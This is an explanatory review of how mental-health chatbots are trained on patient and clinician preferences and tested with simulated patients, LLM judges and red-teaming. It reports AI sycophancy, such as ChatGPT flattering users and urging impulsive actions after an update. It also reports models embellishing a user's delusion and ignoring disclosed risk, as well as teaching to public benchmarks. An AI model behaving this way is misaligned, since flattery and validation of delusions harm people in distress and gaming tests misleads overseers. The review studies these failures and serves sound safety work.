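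In an invented example, a user writes that her friends have stopped inviting her, that they obviously hate her, and that she is cutting them all off tonight. Reply A agrees that they have been cruel and praises her decision. Reply B recognises how much this hurts and asks whether anything else could explain the silence. Of 100 people, 73 find A more empathetic. Training lowers the loss until σ(lead) is 0.73, which means a lead of 1. If β is also 1, training makes A about 2.7 times as likely relative to B as it was before.

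A developer who also cares about safety can use the multi-objective version that Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, proposed:

loss = −average of log σ( lead / w₁ − (w₂ / w₁) × [s(y₁) − s(y₂)] )

The weights *w₁* and *w₂*, which add up to 1, show how much empathy and safety matter. *s* is the safety score that a separately trained model gives each reply. The term with the safety scores is called the margin, and each further goal adds a similar term with its own weight and score.

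If A scores −1 for safety, B scores +1, and both weights are 0.5, the expression inside σ becomes 2 × lead + 2. It must still equal 1 to match the same 73 votes, so the lead must be −0.5. Although most people preferred A, its probability relative to B falls to 0.6 times what it was before.

With enough votes, A, the less safe reply, would still win. If 95 of the 100 had chosen it, the expression would have to equal 3, A would lead by 0.5, and training would make A more likely. This method weighs safety against other considerations and does not set a minimum level of safety.

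### A model trained on 335 people's priorities

Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, used both methods to train a model to reply to people seeking mental health support. They recruited 335 people who had experienced a mental health disorder in the past two years: 124 university students in Los Angeles and 211 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Everyone filled in a questionnaire on their background, diagnoses, treatment and attitudes to AI, and rated the importance of five qualities in therapy: empathy, active listening, support for self-motivated change, trust and rapport, and respect for the patient's autonomy.

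Empathy was the top priority for 62.7 per cent of respondents, so the researchers made it the main training goal. But all five qualities had average ratings between 4.16 and 4.35 out of 5, so people considered them all important. The researchers added safety as a sixth criterion, but the questionnaire had not asked about it, so the survey does not show whether patients value it less than empathy.

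Mistral-7B, a small open model, wrote five replies to each of 2,379 posts by people seeking help on Reddit. The researchers had the replies ranked on each criterion, and used the best and worst reply to each post as a training pair. They then used 600 other posts to compare five models trained in different ways, the original Mistral model and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| How the researchers trained the model | Win rate on empathy | Win rate on safety |
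|---|---|---|
| Preference training for empathy alone | 93.6% | 47.8% |
| Preference training for empathy, with a safety margin | 77.6% | 62.6% |
| A single loss combining both goals | 70.8% | 62.7% |
| Merging one model trained for empathy with one trained for safety | 52.5% | 58.4% |
| Imitating the most empathetic replies | 20.9% | 44.8% |

A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it won against each of the six other models, averaged over the six. The empathy-trained model's 47.8 per cent means that it lost on safety slightly more often than it won, not that about half of its replies were dangerous. The untrained model ranked lower still, so training for empathy alone did not make replies less safe. But the empathy-trained model missed most of the safety improvement that the model with the margin achieved by giving up 16 points on empathy.

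The researchers next trained a model on all five qualities from the questionnaire plus safety. In a new comparison of four models, it won 74.1 per cent of contests on overall preference. The untrained model won 1.1 per cent, and a model trained on general rules of good conversation, such as being clear and relevant, won 56.9 per cent.

But its advantage on safety over the untrained model was only 52.3 per cent to 46.8 per cent, which was not statistically significant. When the researchers had trained for empathy and safety alone, the model had beaten the untrained one on safety in 69.8 per cent of direct comparisons. Beikzadeh and colleagues explain that adding goals weakens the training's influence on each one. They also say that safety must remain a hard constraint, and argue that building it into training prevents models from improving on preference while becoming less safe. The formula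 does not guarantee this, as the example with 95 votes shows.

### Where the 335 people stopped

These win rates are based on GPT-5's choices, not the respondents' own. The researchers selected 150 of the 335 respondents and turned each questionnaire into a profile with the person's age, gender, ethnicity, diagnoses, views on AI and ratings of the five qualities. They then instructed GPT-5 to play that person and judge the replies.

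| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Writing the messages | Reddit users, who did not take part in the study |
| Choosing the criteria | The researchers, drawing on earlier research into what patients find helpful |
| Rating the importance of five criteria | 335 people with lived experience |
| Ranking replies for training | GPT-5, playing 100 of them |
| Setting the weights | The researchers |
| Judging which model won | GPT-5, playing 50 others |
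| Checking the results | Six clinicians and a group of online raters |

There are good reasons to use stand-ins. Fifty profiles ranked the replies to every training post, producing almost 119,000 rankings for each criterion. Few teams could pay people to do that, and people with recent mental health problems would have to read thousands of distressed messages.

A profile contains too little information to reproduce a person's choices. Ratings of 4 for empathy and 4.5 for autonomy hardly determine which of five replies to a stranger's post someone would find empathetic. GPT-5 has to fill in the rest with generalizations about what people of that age, ethnicity and diagnosis would like. The researchers then combined the fifty rankings into one best and one worst reply, so any differences between the profiles disappeared before training began. Although the paper's title includes "personalized",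 the finished model would apply the same priorities to every user.

In the final evaluation, six licensed clinicians compared the six-goal model with the untrained one on 100 posts, without knowing which was which. They chose the trained model more often on every criterion, but their agreement was low. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.184 for safety and 0.048 for overall preference. Allowing ties probably lowered both figures.

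Beikzadeh and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 agrees with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with one another, and can therefore stand in for expert judgement on a large scale. On overall preference, GPT-5 matched the clinicians' majority in 70.3 per cent of the posts without a tie, while individual clinicians matched their colleagues in 65.5 per cent. But GPT-5 chose the trained model every time, so a program that always named the trained model without reading either reply would have scored the same. These figures also imply that most clinicians preferred the untrained model's reply for about 27 of the 100 posts, while the simulated patients never preferred it. On safety, where GPT-5's choices varied, it matched the clinicians' majority less often than individual clinicians did (71.6 against 80 per cent).

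The researchers also asked online raters to compare the two models on 200 posts, with ten raters for each post. The raters preferred the trained model on every criterion, which is better evidence that people like its replies. But the comparison came after training, so these raters could not influence the model.

The 335 people took part at the level of consultation. Their answers had some influence, making empathy the main goal. All participation after the questionnaire was by proxy, with a language model standing in for patients in both training and testing. Calling the method "patient-guided" may make readers think that patients judged the replies.

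Asking each of the 335 people to rank the replies to ten posts would have been a modest change, and the resulting 3,350 real rankings would have made the claim much stronger. The researchers could then have checked whether GPT-5, when playing each person, ranked the replies in the same order as that person did. If it did, the simulated rankings would deserve some trust. Otherwise, the researchers could have trained on the real rankings, which might well have been enough for one or two criteria.

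### Replies that please and replies that help

Even with real patients in place of the profiles, preference training would reinforce whatever people liked about a reply, including things that are bad for them. In the example above, reply A is more comforting to read that evening, but it encourages a lonely person to give up her friends.

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Among other changes, the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had held flattery in check.

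Before OpenAI launched an update to GPT‑4o, some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI followed their preference. It began to withdraw the update three days after the launch. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The episode shows what can happen when a company treats users' approval as evidence that a reply is good for them, although clicking such a button is not participation.

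*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that measured this conflict. In one, 800 people discussed a real dispute from their own lives with a chatbot that either tended to affirm their actions or did not. Those who talked to the affirming chatbot were about 25 per cent more convinced that they were right and about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Across the experiments, people nevertheless rated the affirming replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Neither warning people that a reply came from an AI nor making the tone less friendly reduced the effect.

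These participants were members of the general public, and the researchers measured their intentions immediately afterwards, not their later behaviour. The effect could be larger on someone in distress, though the experiments did not test this. Depression can make a person certain that she is a burden to others, and agreement would confirm the belief that is hurting her.

Affirmation can also be subtle enough that readers overlook it. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) collected almost 9,000 replies by GPT-5.6 to Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. They distinguished between soothing the user, offering another way to see the situation (reframing) and endorsing the user's account of who was to blame and why. When told to answer as a close friend, the model soothed and endorsed more than usual and reframed less. When told to answer as a therapist,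 it soothed and reframed more than usual and endorsed less.

Ninety-four American adults then each read one post and the three replies to it. They rated the friend's reply 2.87 out of 4 for helpfulness and the therapist's 2.78, nearly the same. Even with a checklist of the behaviours to look for, they found only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that two clinically trained raters had both identified.

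The number of instances is small, so the true detection rate could be anywhere from 42 to 75 per cent. The experts agreed only moderately on endorsement, with a kappa of 0.40. The adults were also judging replies to strangers. Someone reading a reply about her own sister might notice more, because she knows the facts, or less, because she wants to hear that she is right. Chi and colleagues also point out that endorsement is not always a mistake, since a person who has suffered unfair treatment may need someone to say it was unfair.

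Together, the two studies suggest that training a model on votes between replies would at best fail to discourage endorsement, and would sometimes reward it. People preferred the affirming replies in the experiments where the affirmation was more blatant, and were indifferent where it was subtler.

Asking professionals for their preferences instead may not help. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, took 90 questions that therapists had answered on a public website and paired a therapist's answer to each with one by ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. They asked 150 users and 23 licensed therapists to rate the answers without telling them that some came from AI. Both groups rated the models' answers higher overall and for clarity, support and respect. The therapists also found them more professionally acceptable.

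*Mind Companion* (2026) reports a similar result with a newer model, GPT-5.2. Eleven mental health professionals compared its replies with human therapists' in ten exchanges and rated GPT-5.2 higher on every quality.

Users and experts agreed in these comparisons, so preference and professional judgement need not conflict. But a therapist rating a single answer is also judging how it reads. Wang and colleagues warn that a poorly rated answer may have more therapeutic value, and that the therapists on the website were writing public posts, not treating their own patients. The models' answers were also longer, which may have made them look more thorough.

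At the end of the study, 76 per cent of users said they would rather turn to a human therapist for help, and only 9 per cent leaned towards a language model. Seventy per cent of the therapists said they were extremely unlikely to recommend a model for the kind of advice a patient gets in a therapy session. A team that had collected only votes on replies would have concluded that people preferred the model. People cannot use votes on pairs of replies to say that they want someone who is accountable or who will remember the conversation next week, so a team has to ask about those wishes separately.

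### What patients notice and experts miss

Developers still have reason to listen to patients as well as experts, because experts' ratings are preferences too. Jafari and colleagues note that the psychiatrists in their study applied standards that partly reflected their existing views on whether and how AI should provide mental health support.

People with lived experience can also recognise harm in replies that look correct. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) describes a test of language models that a Microsoft team developed with disabled people, including people with mental health conditions. More than 100 people took part in workshops, and the contributors with disabilities could in effect veto any category of harm they did not recognise as meaningful. One test message comes from a user who feels unsafe leaving the house and asks for a list of everything that could go wrong outside.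 A full list answers the question but feeds the fear that keeps a person with agoraphobia indoors. In another example, a model's reply validated the compulsions of a user with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

Four people with lived experience of disability labelled 525 replies. A fifth person, an expert in testing AI systems for harm who had no lived experience of disability, settled their disagreements and flagged fewer of the subtle harms. Two automatic filters for offensive content caught 1 and 2 per cent of the replies that the labellers considered harmful. Such filters look for insults and threats, which are not the main danger in a conversation with a person in distress. These limits are a reason to give little weight to another result from Beikzadeh and colleagues, that filters of this kind found slightly fewer toxic replies from their trained model.

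The evidence from *DisaBench* has limits. One person's judgement cannot show how experts in general would rate the replies, and that person was not a clinician. A therapist who treats anxiety would probably have seen what was wrong with the list of dangers. The labellers, who included the researchers, often disagreed, especially about whether a reply was pitying. The test therefore shows that lived experience adds something to ordinary safety testing, but not that it adds anything to clinical training.

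Clinical training can make it harder to judge how patients will react to certain words. In *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services* (2026), a peer worker warned that a term like "suicidal ideation" can be triggering, and that people will stop engaging if a service does not meet them where they are. A service user described models as "collecting bits and pieces and putting you in a category". A clinician might rate a reply highly for using the accepted term and not realise that it led the reader to close the chat.

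Patients and experts miss different things. Patients, like everyone else, may not notice when a reply flatters them, but they know better than anyone which replies humiliated them and which fed a habit they are trying to break.

### Asking better questions than "which do you prefer?"

A single vote for the better reply mixes all this together. A team can learn more by asking patients narrower questions, such as whether they felt understood, whether anything in the reply would have made them stop reading, and whether the reply encouraged something they later regretted. The team would have to ask the last question days or weeks after the conversation. Clinicians can separately judge whether a reply accepts an interpretation that the model cannot check. Chi and colleagues recommend treating soothing and endorsement as separate training targets, so that a model can comfort someone without agreeing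 that her friends hate her.

The multi-objective method can treat these answers as separate goals. To make safety a minimum requirement, the team could have clinicians remove clearly dangerous replies before patients vote. The low agreement among clinicians is a reason to limit these removals to obvious cases, such as a reply that describes a method of suicide or confirms a delusion. A broader veto would let one clinician's opinion remove replies that patients find valuable.

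Someone still has to set the weights, and in the 335-person study the researchers did, giving empathy and safety 0.5 each in the two-goal version. Zhou and colleagues designed their method to produce a series of models with different weights, so that different groups can use different ones. A team could train five versions, ranging from one that strongly favours empathy to one that strongly favours safety, and have each answer the same twenty messages. Patients, carers and clinicians could then compare the replies side by side and discuss which version they would want a friend to use. Their choice would apply to every later conversation, whereas a vote on one pair of replies has only a tiny effect on the model.

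## Testing with clinicians, patients and simulated patients

Whichever version a team chooses, it then has to check how the chatbot behaves in far more conversations than patients and clinicians could hold or read. Developers have therefore begun to use one language model to simulate the patient and another to score the chatbot's replies. People with relevant experience can still shape these tests by creating the simulated patients, writing the scoring rules and checking the scores.

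### The steps of an automated test

VERA-MH, developed by the American mental health company Spring Health, is a public test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) describe the current version in *VERA-MH*. Clinicians first set the risk levels of its 100 fictional users: 30 high, 30 medium, 30 low and 10 none. The team then assigned each user other traits at random, such as age, money worries and openness about suicidal thoughts. GPT-5.2 wrote the details of their lives, Grok 4 supplied some of their phrases, and clinicians checked the list.

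A simulated patient, here a language model instructed to act as a fictional user, talks to the chatbot for up to 30 turns. Belli and colleagues recommend two conversations for each fictional user, because a chatbot may answer well in one and badly in the other.

Another language model, the judge, reads each conversation and answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no, from a rubric written by clinicians. The rubric covers whether the chatbot detects possible risk, asks about it, guides the user to human help, is supportive and keeps to the limits of what an AI should do. The questions on each subject are ordered from the most to the least serious fault. When the judge finds a fault, it records "high potential for harm" or "suboptimal" and moves to the next subject. A chatbot is rated "best practice" only if the judge finds no fault. In an earlier version, the judge received the whole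 rubric at once, and nobody could tell why it had chosen a rating. Developers can now see which question their chatbot failed. Testing one company's model costs about $220.

AI developers, practising clinicians and suicide prevention experts designed VERA-MH together. People with lived experience, advocacy groups and policymakers could comment during a public consultation, which is the lowest of the four levels of participation. The consultation came after the developers had chosen the subject and released a working version.

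### Whether the judge agrees with clinicians

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, compared the judge's ratings with those of clinicians, using an earlier version that had ten fictional users. They generated 90 conversations, 30 each with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Six licensed clinicians from Spring Health trained on the rubric. Three of them rated each conversation on the five subjects without knowing which chatbot had taken part, giving 1,350 ratings in total.

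The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read in the same way as kappa.

| Comparison | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with one another | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o as judge with the clinicians' consensus | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o as an extra rater among the clinicians | 0.76 |
| Four different judge models with one another | 0.78 |
| One judge model with itself over five runs | 0.92 to 0.98 |

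The consensus was the rating that at least two of the three clinicians gave. The 0.76 is the fairer comparison, and it suggests that GPT-4o behaves much like another clinician from the same group. The 0.81 does not show that it judges better than a clinician, because a consensus removes individual slips, so any careful rater should agree with it more than with a single colleague. The last row shows only that each judge is consistent, and a judge could be consistent while making the same mistake every time.

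Bentley and colleagues also compared the judge's ratings with those of each individual clinician. In 61 of the 1,350 pairs, or 4.5 per cent, the clinician found high potential for harm and the judge gave a milder rating. The opposite happened in 53 pairs. The 4.5 per cent is low partly because clinicians gave the most severe rating in only about 323 pairs, and the judge was too lenient in about 19 per cent of those. Measured against the consensus, the four judge models caught 77 to 85 per cent of the harmful ratings.

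The clinicians also disagreed at times. They were unanimous on 336 of the 450 items, but when they disagreed, they most often split between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". The same answer can receive both ratings because a single serious fault determines the rating.

An alpha of 0.77 is still far above the agreement among the three psychiatrists who scored chatbot replies for Jafari and colleagues. Much of the difference comes from the rubric, which settles in advance some questions on which clinicians differ. Those psychiatrists disagreed over whether a chatbot must remind users that they are talking to an AI, whereas VERA-MH's rubric rates omitting the reminder as suboptimal. High agreement shows that trained clinicians can apply the rule consistently, but not that the rule is right. All six raters also worked for the company that developed the test, and the researchers hold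 shares in that company.

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of 125 combinations of models and settings on 200 fictional patients, covering suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse. Its judge, also GPT-4o, matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2 per cent of items, while pairs of clinicians agreed on 89.4 per cent. These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement, which is high for some items because they almost always have the same answer. On the severity of suicide risk, which is harder to rate, the judge matched the consensus 77.5 per cent of the time and pairs of clinicians agreed 65.7 per cent of the time.

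### Testing replies to people with psychosis

*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of chatbot replies to people with psychosis. The researchers took published case descriptions, in which clinicians recount what patients believed, heard or saw, and had Claude rewrite each one as a first-person message to a chatbot. They sent 16 of these messages to four models and collected 64 replies.

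Three clinical psychologists, one of them a co-author, and two psychiatrists helped to develop seven yes-or-no criteria, including whether a reply validates a delusion, embellishes it or fails to suggest professional help. Two raters without clinical training applied the criteria to every reply, agreeing with a kappa of 0.80, and then settled their differences. The judges were therefore assessed against lay people's interpretation of the clinicians' criteria.

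Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with this standard at a kappa of 0.75, Qwen at 0.68 and Kimi at 0.56. A majority vote of the three reached 0.74, no better than Gemini alone. Gemini agreed perfectly on whether a reply recommended professional help, which is easy to check. The majority vote reached only 0.34 on whether a reply embellished the delusion, a serious weakness because embellishment may be the most dangerous of the seven faults. In one example, a user believed that hostile forces wanted to steal their powers, and Llama suggested a protective barrier.

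Under the criteria, it is also a fault to challenge a delusion or to give any advice except to seek professional help. OpenAI's published example of a good reply would fail on both counts, because it tells the user that no aircraft can insert thoughts and leads a calming exercise. Both teams consulted clinicians but arrived at conflicting rules. People who have recovered from a psychotic episode could say which reply would have kept them talking and which would have frightened them, but neither team describes asking them.

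The test is small, with only 16 messages. Each is a single message, so the test cannot show whether a model would gradually come to agree with a user's delusion over a conversation. All 16 express psychosis, so a chatbot that treated every unusual belief as a symptom could do well.

### A test built with a hospital's clinicians

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave clinicians more influence in *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake*. Five computer scientists and five behavioural-health professionals and trainees at Johns Hopkins University built a platform for testing chatbots that conduct a psychiatric patient's first interview. The team met weekly and settled design questions by running a pilot or taking a vote. The clinicians were collaborators in the design, but nobody joined the team as a patient.

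The clinical members of the team wrote the simulated patients' histories. The first simulated patient invented medical details during the interview and then changed them, so the team gave each patient about 200 memories. Ten hold facts that an interviewer should discover, such as a family history of mental illness, and a language model wrote the other 190. For each question, the program finds the five memories closest in meaning, and the model uses them to answer. The simulated patients do not mention self-harm unless the interviewer asks directly and carefully.

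After pilot sessions with 35 medical students and clinicians, the team replaced three eight-minute interviews with one 20-minute interview, because people ran out of time or gave up. The team then compared six interviews by clinicians with ten by GPT-4o, using the same two simulated patients.

| | Clinicians | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts discovered | 7 of 18 | 22 of 25 |
| Interviews that identified the safety concern | 3 of 6 | 9 of 10 |
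| Identified concerns explored in detail | 2 of 3 | 3 of 9 |

GPT-4o would have been far ahead if the test had counted only facts. But in six of its ten interviews, the patient disclosed something worrying and GPT-4o changed the subject without acknowledging it. One clinician who received a similar answer asked about it in six consecutive messages.

The numbers are too small to rank GPT-4o against psychiatrists. GPT-4o also filled in the forms used to score the transcripts, including those of its own interviews. Bentley and colleagues advise against using a model to evaluate its own output because the model may favour it. The team has not yet compared its simulated patients with real ones.

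### How simulated patients differ from real ones

The first simulated users in VERA-MH wrote several polished paragraphs at a time, described their feelings between asterisks and thanked the chatbot effusively. Belli and colleagues then told them to leave when a conversation stopped being useful, and many left in apparent frustration.

In the validation study, clinicians gave the simulated users a median of 4 out of 5 for realism as people with mental health concerns but only 3 for their way of communicating, and some found them repetitive. The simulated users often failed to follow their instructions about how openly to discuss suicidal thoughts. Clinicians' ratings of openness matched the intended level in only 36.5 per cent of cases. A developer therefore cannot rely on these simulated users to test how a chatbot treats someone who only hints at suicide. Clinicians' ratings of risk matched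 the intended level in 72 per cent of cases, and in nearly all the mismatches clinicians saw less risk than intended.

Even elaborately simulated patients can still sound unrealistic. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) simulated 15 patients with alcohol use disorder, based on types identified in a survey of 1,484 people with alcohol dependence. Their program tracks each patient's hopelessness, craving and other states and updates them after every message. Nine psychology and nursing professionals and students rated the patients' realism 3.77 out of 5 overall. One compared a patient's speech to "a dramatic Disney movie", but added that people may well write more dramatically than they speak. Another described two AIs stuck in a loop.

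Steenstra and colleagues argue that simulated patients can reveal harm that human testers cannot, because a clinician playing a patient is not really affected by the conversation and will not relapse after repeated bad advice. A language model cannot relapse either. After each session, a model generates an account of the patient's week, including whether the patient drinks, drops out or attempts suicide. These outcomes depend on the model's assumptions about how people react, so the method can identify kinds of conversation that deserve study but not how often they harm anyone.

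Vowels and colleagues more directly compared their simulated patients' messages with those of real users in 50 conversations with Amanda, a voice-based chatbot. The two sets of messages overlapped considerably in wording and meaning. But the studies that supplied the real conversations had excluded people at risk, so the researchers could compare only the simulated patients without risk. It is still unknown how closely a simulated suicidal person resembles a real one, which is the more important question for a safety test.

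| Test | Who created the patients | Check on realism |
|---|---|---|
| VERA-MH | Clinicians, with GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 | Clinicians' ratings of an earlier version |
| K-Bench | Researchers, drawing on material from lived experience | Comparison with real users not at risk |
| Psychosis test | Clinicians' case descriptions, which Claude rewrote | None reported |
| Intake platform | Clinical team members and a language model | Ratings by six clinicians |
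| Alcohol test | Researchers, drawing on a survey | Ratings by nine professionals and students |

Clinicians are not necessarily the best judges of whether simulated patients are realistic. Belli and colleagues point out that clinicians are probably most familiar with therapy transcripts, whereas people tend to be much more direct with chatbots. People who have written to a chatbot while in distress know what such messages are like. They could rewrite the simulated patients' messages, or pick them out from a set that also includes real ones, without having to relive a crisis at length.

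Tests with simulated patients can also leave people out. Belli and colleagues did not give their fictional users a race, because language models tend to rely on stereotypes when playing people from particular groups. This precaution is reasonable, but it means that VERA-MH cannot detect the kind of mistake ChatGPT made when it assumed an international student was an immigrant.

### Whether affected people find more failures

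For *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) asked 43 therapists and trainees to play fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open model. Each message introduced one more risk factor for suicide, such as hopelessness or a previous attempt, and the therapists assessed each reply. As disclosures accumulated, the model became less likely to invite the client to keep talking. A test using single messages could not have detected this change. Judd and colleagues acknowledge that their therapists may be very different from the people who use chatbots in a crisis.

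Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, instead recruited testers from the group that the harm affects. The testers were 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, who are commonly stereotyped as less able. They were not psychiatric patients. The researchers excluded seven applicants whose questionnaire answers suggested trauma symptoms, and gave them information about counselling.

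Each participant spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot produce stereotyped replies about people like them. Participants judged that 52 of 82 attempts succeeded, 16 failed and 14 were unclear. The most common fault, identified 35 times, was a reply that assumed regional universities were inferior. In 27 cases the chatbot presented discrimination as a fact of life without criticising it. Participants also objected when the chatbot advised overcoming discrimination through personal effort, which an outsider might have read as encouragement.

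Testing raised the participants' average distress by about one standard deviation, a large effect. They felt more stigmatised afterwards and thought less well of their group, although their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. Five had reactions worrying enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One participant's heart pounded, and others felt that their future might not turn out well. Another said of the chatbot's replies that "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me". Yet 14 of the 20 would have liked more time, and some were proud of what they had found. The researchers did not follow the participants up, so nobody knows how long the distress lasted.

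The study shows that affected people can find many failures in a short time, but not that others would have missed them, because no outsiders attempted the same task. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. That suggests the two groups differ in what they notice or tolerate, which matters when a team decides what counts as a failure.

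In mental health, the closest evidence comes from *DisaBench*, which did not compare clinicians with people who have lived experience. A better experiment would give patients, clinicians and ordinary testers the same chatbot for the same length of time. A mixed panel would then judge all the transcripts without knowing who produced them, and the researchers would count the serious failures that only one group found.

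Even if patients did find more failures, they should not necessarily be the ones to provoke them. Kim and colleagues excluded people with trauma symptoms, and their participants still suffered. A similar session might affect a person with depression more, particularly if the chatbot agreed with her worst thoughts about herself. Patients could instead describe the situations that worry them and decide which replies count as failures, while simulated patients hold the conversations. Patients who want to test the chatbot themselves would need to be able to choose their scenarios and get support, as other testers do.

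### What a passed test shows

How much a good result means depends first on how many conversations the team ran. If a chatbot responds dangerously in one conversation in a thousand, as in the earlier example, a test of 200 conversations has only an 18 per cent chance of including such a response. If the judge recognises four out of five dangerous responses, the chance of catching one falls to about 15 per cent. A 95 per cent chance of catching at least one would take about 3,700 conversations, which a company could easily afford at VERA-MH's price of roughly a dollar each. But running the same 100 fictional users 37 times each would reveal little about how the chatbot responds to people unlike them.

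The test also has to match the product. VERA-MH and K-Bench examine the text a model produces when a program calls it directly, so they leave out the pop-up warnings, memory of earlier conversations and human reviewers that a finished product may have. Instructions that developers add can also change the result. When Vowels and colleagues compared 61 pairs of otherwise identical set-ups, adding instructions to act therapeutically raised the score for handling risk in 24 pairs and lowered it in 37. A company therefore cannot assume that its support chatbot would score the same as the underlying model.

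K-Bench is more informative about differences between models. Almost all scored well for supportive conversation, but scores for exploring risk, such as asking about immediate danger and sources of protection, ranged from 22 to 93 out of 100. GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score and Claude Fable 5 the highest for handling risk. Developers can use these results to decide what to fix or which model to avoid. However, the results cover a single conversation in English of up to 20 turns, and Vowels and colleagues did not measure whether anyone sought help or felt better. Even a chatbot that asks the right questions about suicide may have no way to find out where the user is or whether help arrived.

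Developers can also train a model to do well on a particular test. Spring Health publishes VERA-MH's fictional users and rubric, which makes such training easier but lets patients and clinicians object to both. Vowels and colleagues keep K-Bench's simulated patients and scoring examples secret, which protects the test from such training but prevents outsiders from checking whether the patients are believable. A panel of patients and clinicians could review the hidden material under a confidentiality agreement and publish its objections without revealing the cases.

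A failure is usually stronger evidence than a pass, because it leaves a transcript that people can read and dispute. Even so, simulated and real conversations can give different results. GPT-5.6 did worse than its predecessor on self-harm in simulated conversations but not in real ones. The simulated users may have been unrealistic, or the trials may have included too few people in crisis to reveal the problem. OpenAI could not determine which explanation was right by running more simulated conversations of the same kind.

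## Use in care, complaints and withdrawal

Some problems appear only after patients and clinicians start using a tool. Before they start, a service has to decide who will see the tool's output, when a person will take over from it, and how complaints will reach someone who can change the tool.

### A dashboard for the minutes before an appointment

In some tools only the clinician sees the output. Zou, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, describe a dashboard that combines a clinician's notes, transcripts of earlier sessions, the patient's questionnaire scores, and data such as sleep and steps from a phone or watch. It uses statistical tests and a language model to look for changes since the last appointment, and the model writes them up as short findings. Each finding has a button that opens the data it is based on.

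Five psychiatrists and psychologists helped design MIND over two months. Each met two designers for sessions of about an hour, where one designer led the discussion while the other changed the prototype. The first versions consisted mainly of charts, which the experts found overwhelming. One explained that clinicians often have about five minutes to review a patient, so the team switched to brief text with charts on request.

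The experts also wanted the model not to diagnose patients, and two of them checked batches of its findings. One asked for a more descriptive finding than "Sleep disturbances co-occur with high negative affect and digital rumination". The team then steered the model towards plainer observations about bedtimes and night waking, which leave the interpretation to the clinician.

Zou and colleagues tested the resulting dashboard, MIND, with 16 other licensed clinicians. Each had six minutes to review one fictional patient using MIND and six minutes to review another using a plain dashboard, which showed the same data in four separate tabs. They then summarised each patient aloud and rated both dashboards.

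| Average rating out of 7 | MIND | Plain dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals hidden findings | 5.75 | 3.93 |
| Supports decisions | 5.68 | 4.62 |
| Could save time | 6.25 | 4.69 |
| Clinically relevant | 6.13 | 6.13 |
| Trustworthy | 5.93 | 5.87 |

The first three differences were statistically significant, and all 16 clinicians preferred MIND. Because the data were the same, this is good evidence that they liked the way MIND presents them. But the researchers did not score the spoken summaries, so nobody knows whether MIND helped clinicians understand the patients better. The clinicians were also unusually favourable to AI, averaging 8 out of 10 on a questionnaire about it.

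Most of the clinicians checked the underlying data before making a judgement, but two seemed to trust the system too much. One said, "I trust AI fully". Researchers could usefully test this further by inserting false findings and counting how many clinicians notice them.

No patients helped to design or test the MIND dashboard, although its findings are about them. A patient could explain a late bedtime that the dashboard presents as a change in sleeping pattern. Patients might also object to the data it uses. One clinician was nervous about having transcripts of therapy sessions in medical records, and another said that a breach could change patients' lives. Zou and colleagues suggest that future versions support decisions that patients and clinicians make together.

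### What clinicians fear and ask for

Clinicians are usually less enthusiastic than these 16. *Clinicians' Attitudes and Perceptions on the Adoption of AI in Mental Health Care* (Hudson, Phan and Randall, 2026) reviewed 35 studies and found cautious optimism that depended on the task. Clinicians were most willing to use AI for notes, reports and session summaries. They were more wary of tools that influence diagnosis or treatment, respond to a crisis or talk to patients directly.

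Clinicians feared leaks of sensitive records, unsafe advice and too much trust in answers that sound authoritative. Some expected employers to promote AI as a cheaper substitute for their work. Clinicians were also unsure whether the patient, the clinician, the health service or the developer would be held responsible for any harm. They wanted training, clear rules on accountability and continued human oversight, and in some studies they asked to help design the tools or plan their introduction.

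Many also met patients who already used chatbots to interpret symptoms or prepare for appointments. Even a clinic that adopts no AI tools therefore needs to teach its staff how to ask patients about them.

These findings are mostly about expectations, since many of the clinicians had little experience of AI in clinical work. Fourteen of the 35 studies examined views of AI in general. Psychiatrists took part in 20 studies and support workers in only 4, so the review provides little evidence about what support workers want.

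Clinicians repeatedly asked for human oversight, but it takes time. A clinician with five minutes to prepare cannot check every finding against the raw data, yet the service may still hold her responsible for mistakes by the tool that she had no time to catch. A service that promises oversight should therefore measure how long checking takes and reduce clinicians' other work accordingly.

### Copewell and its first users

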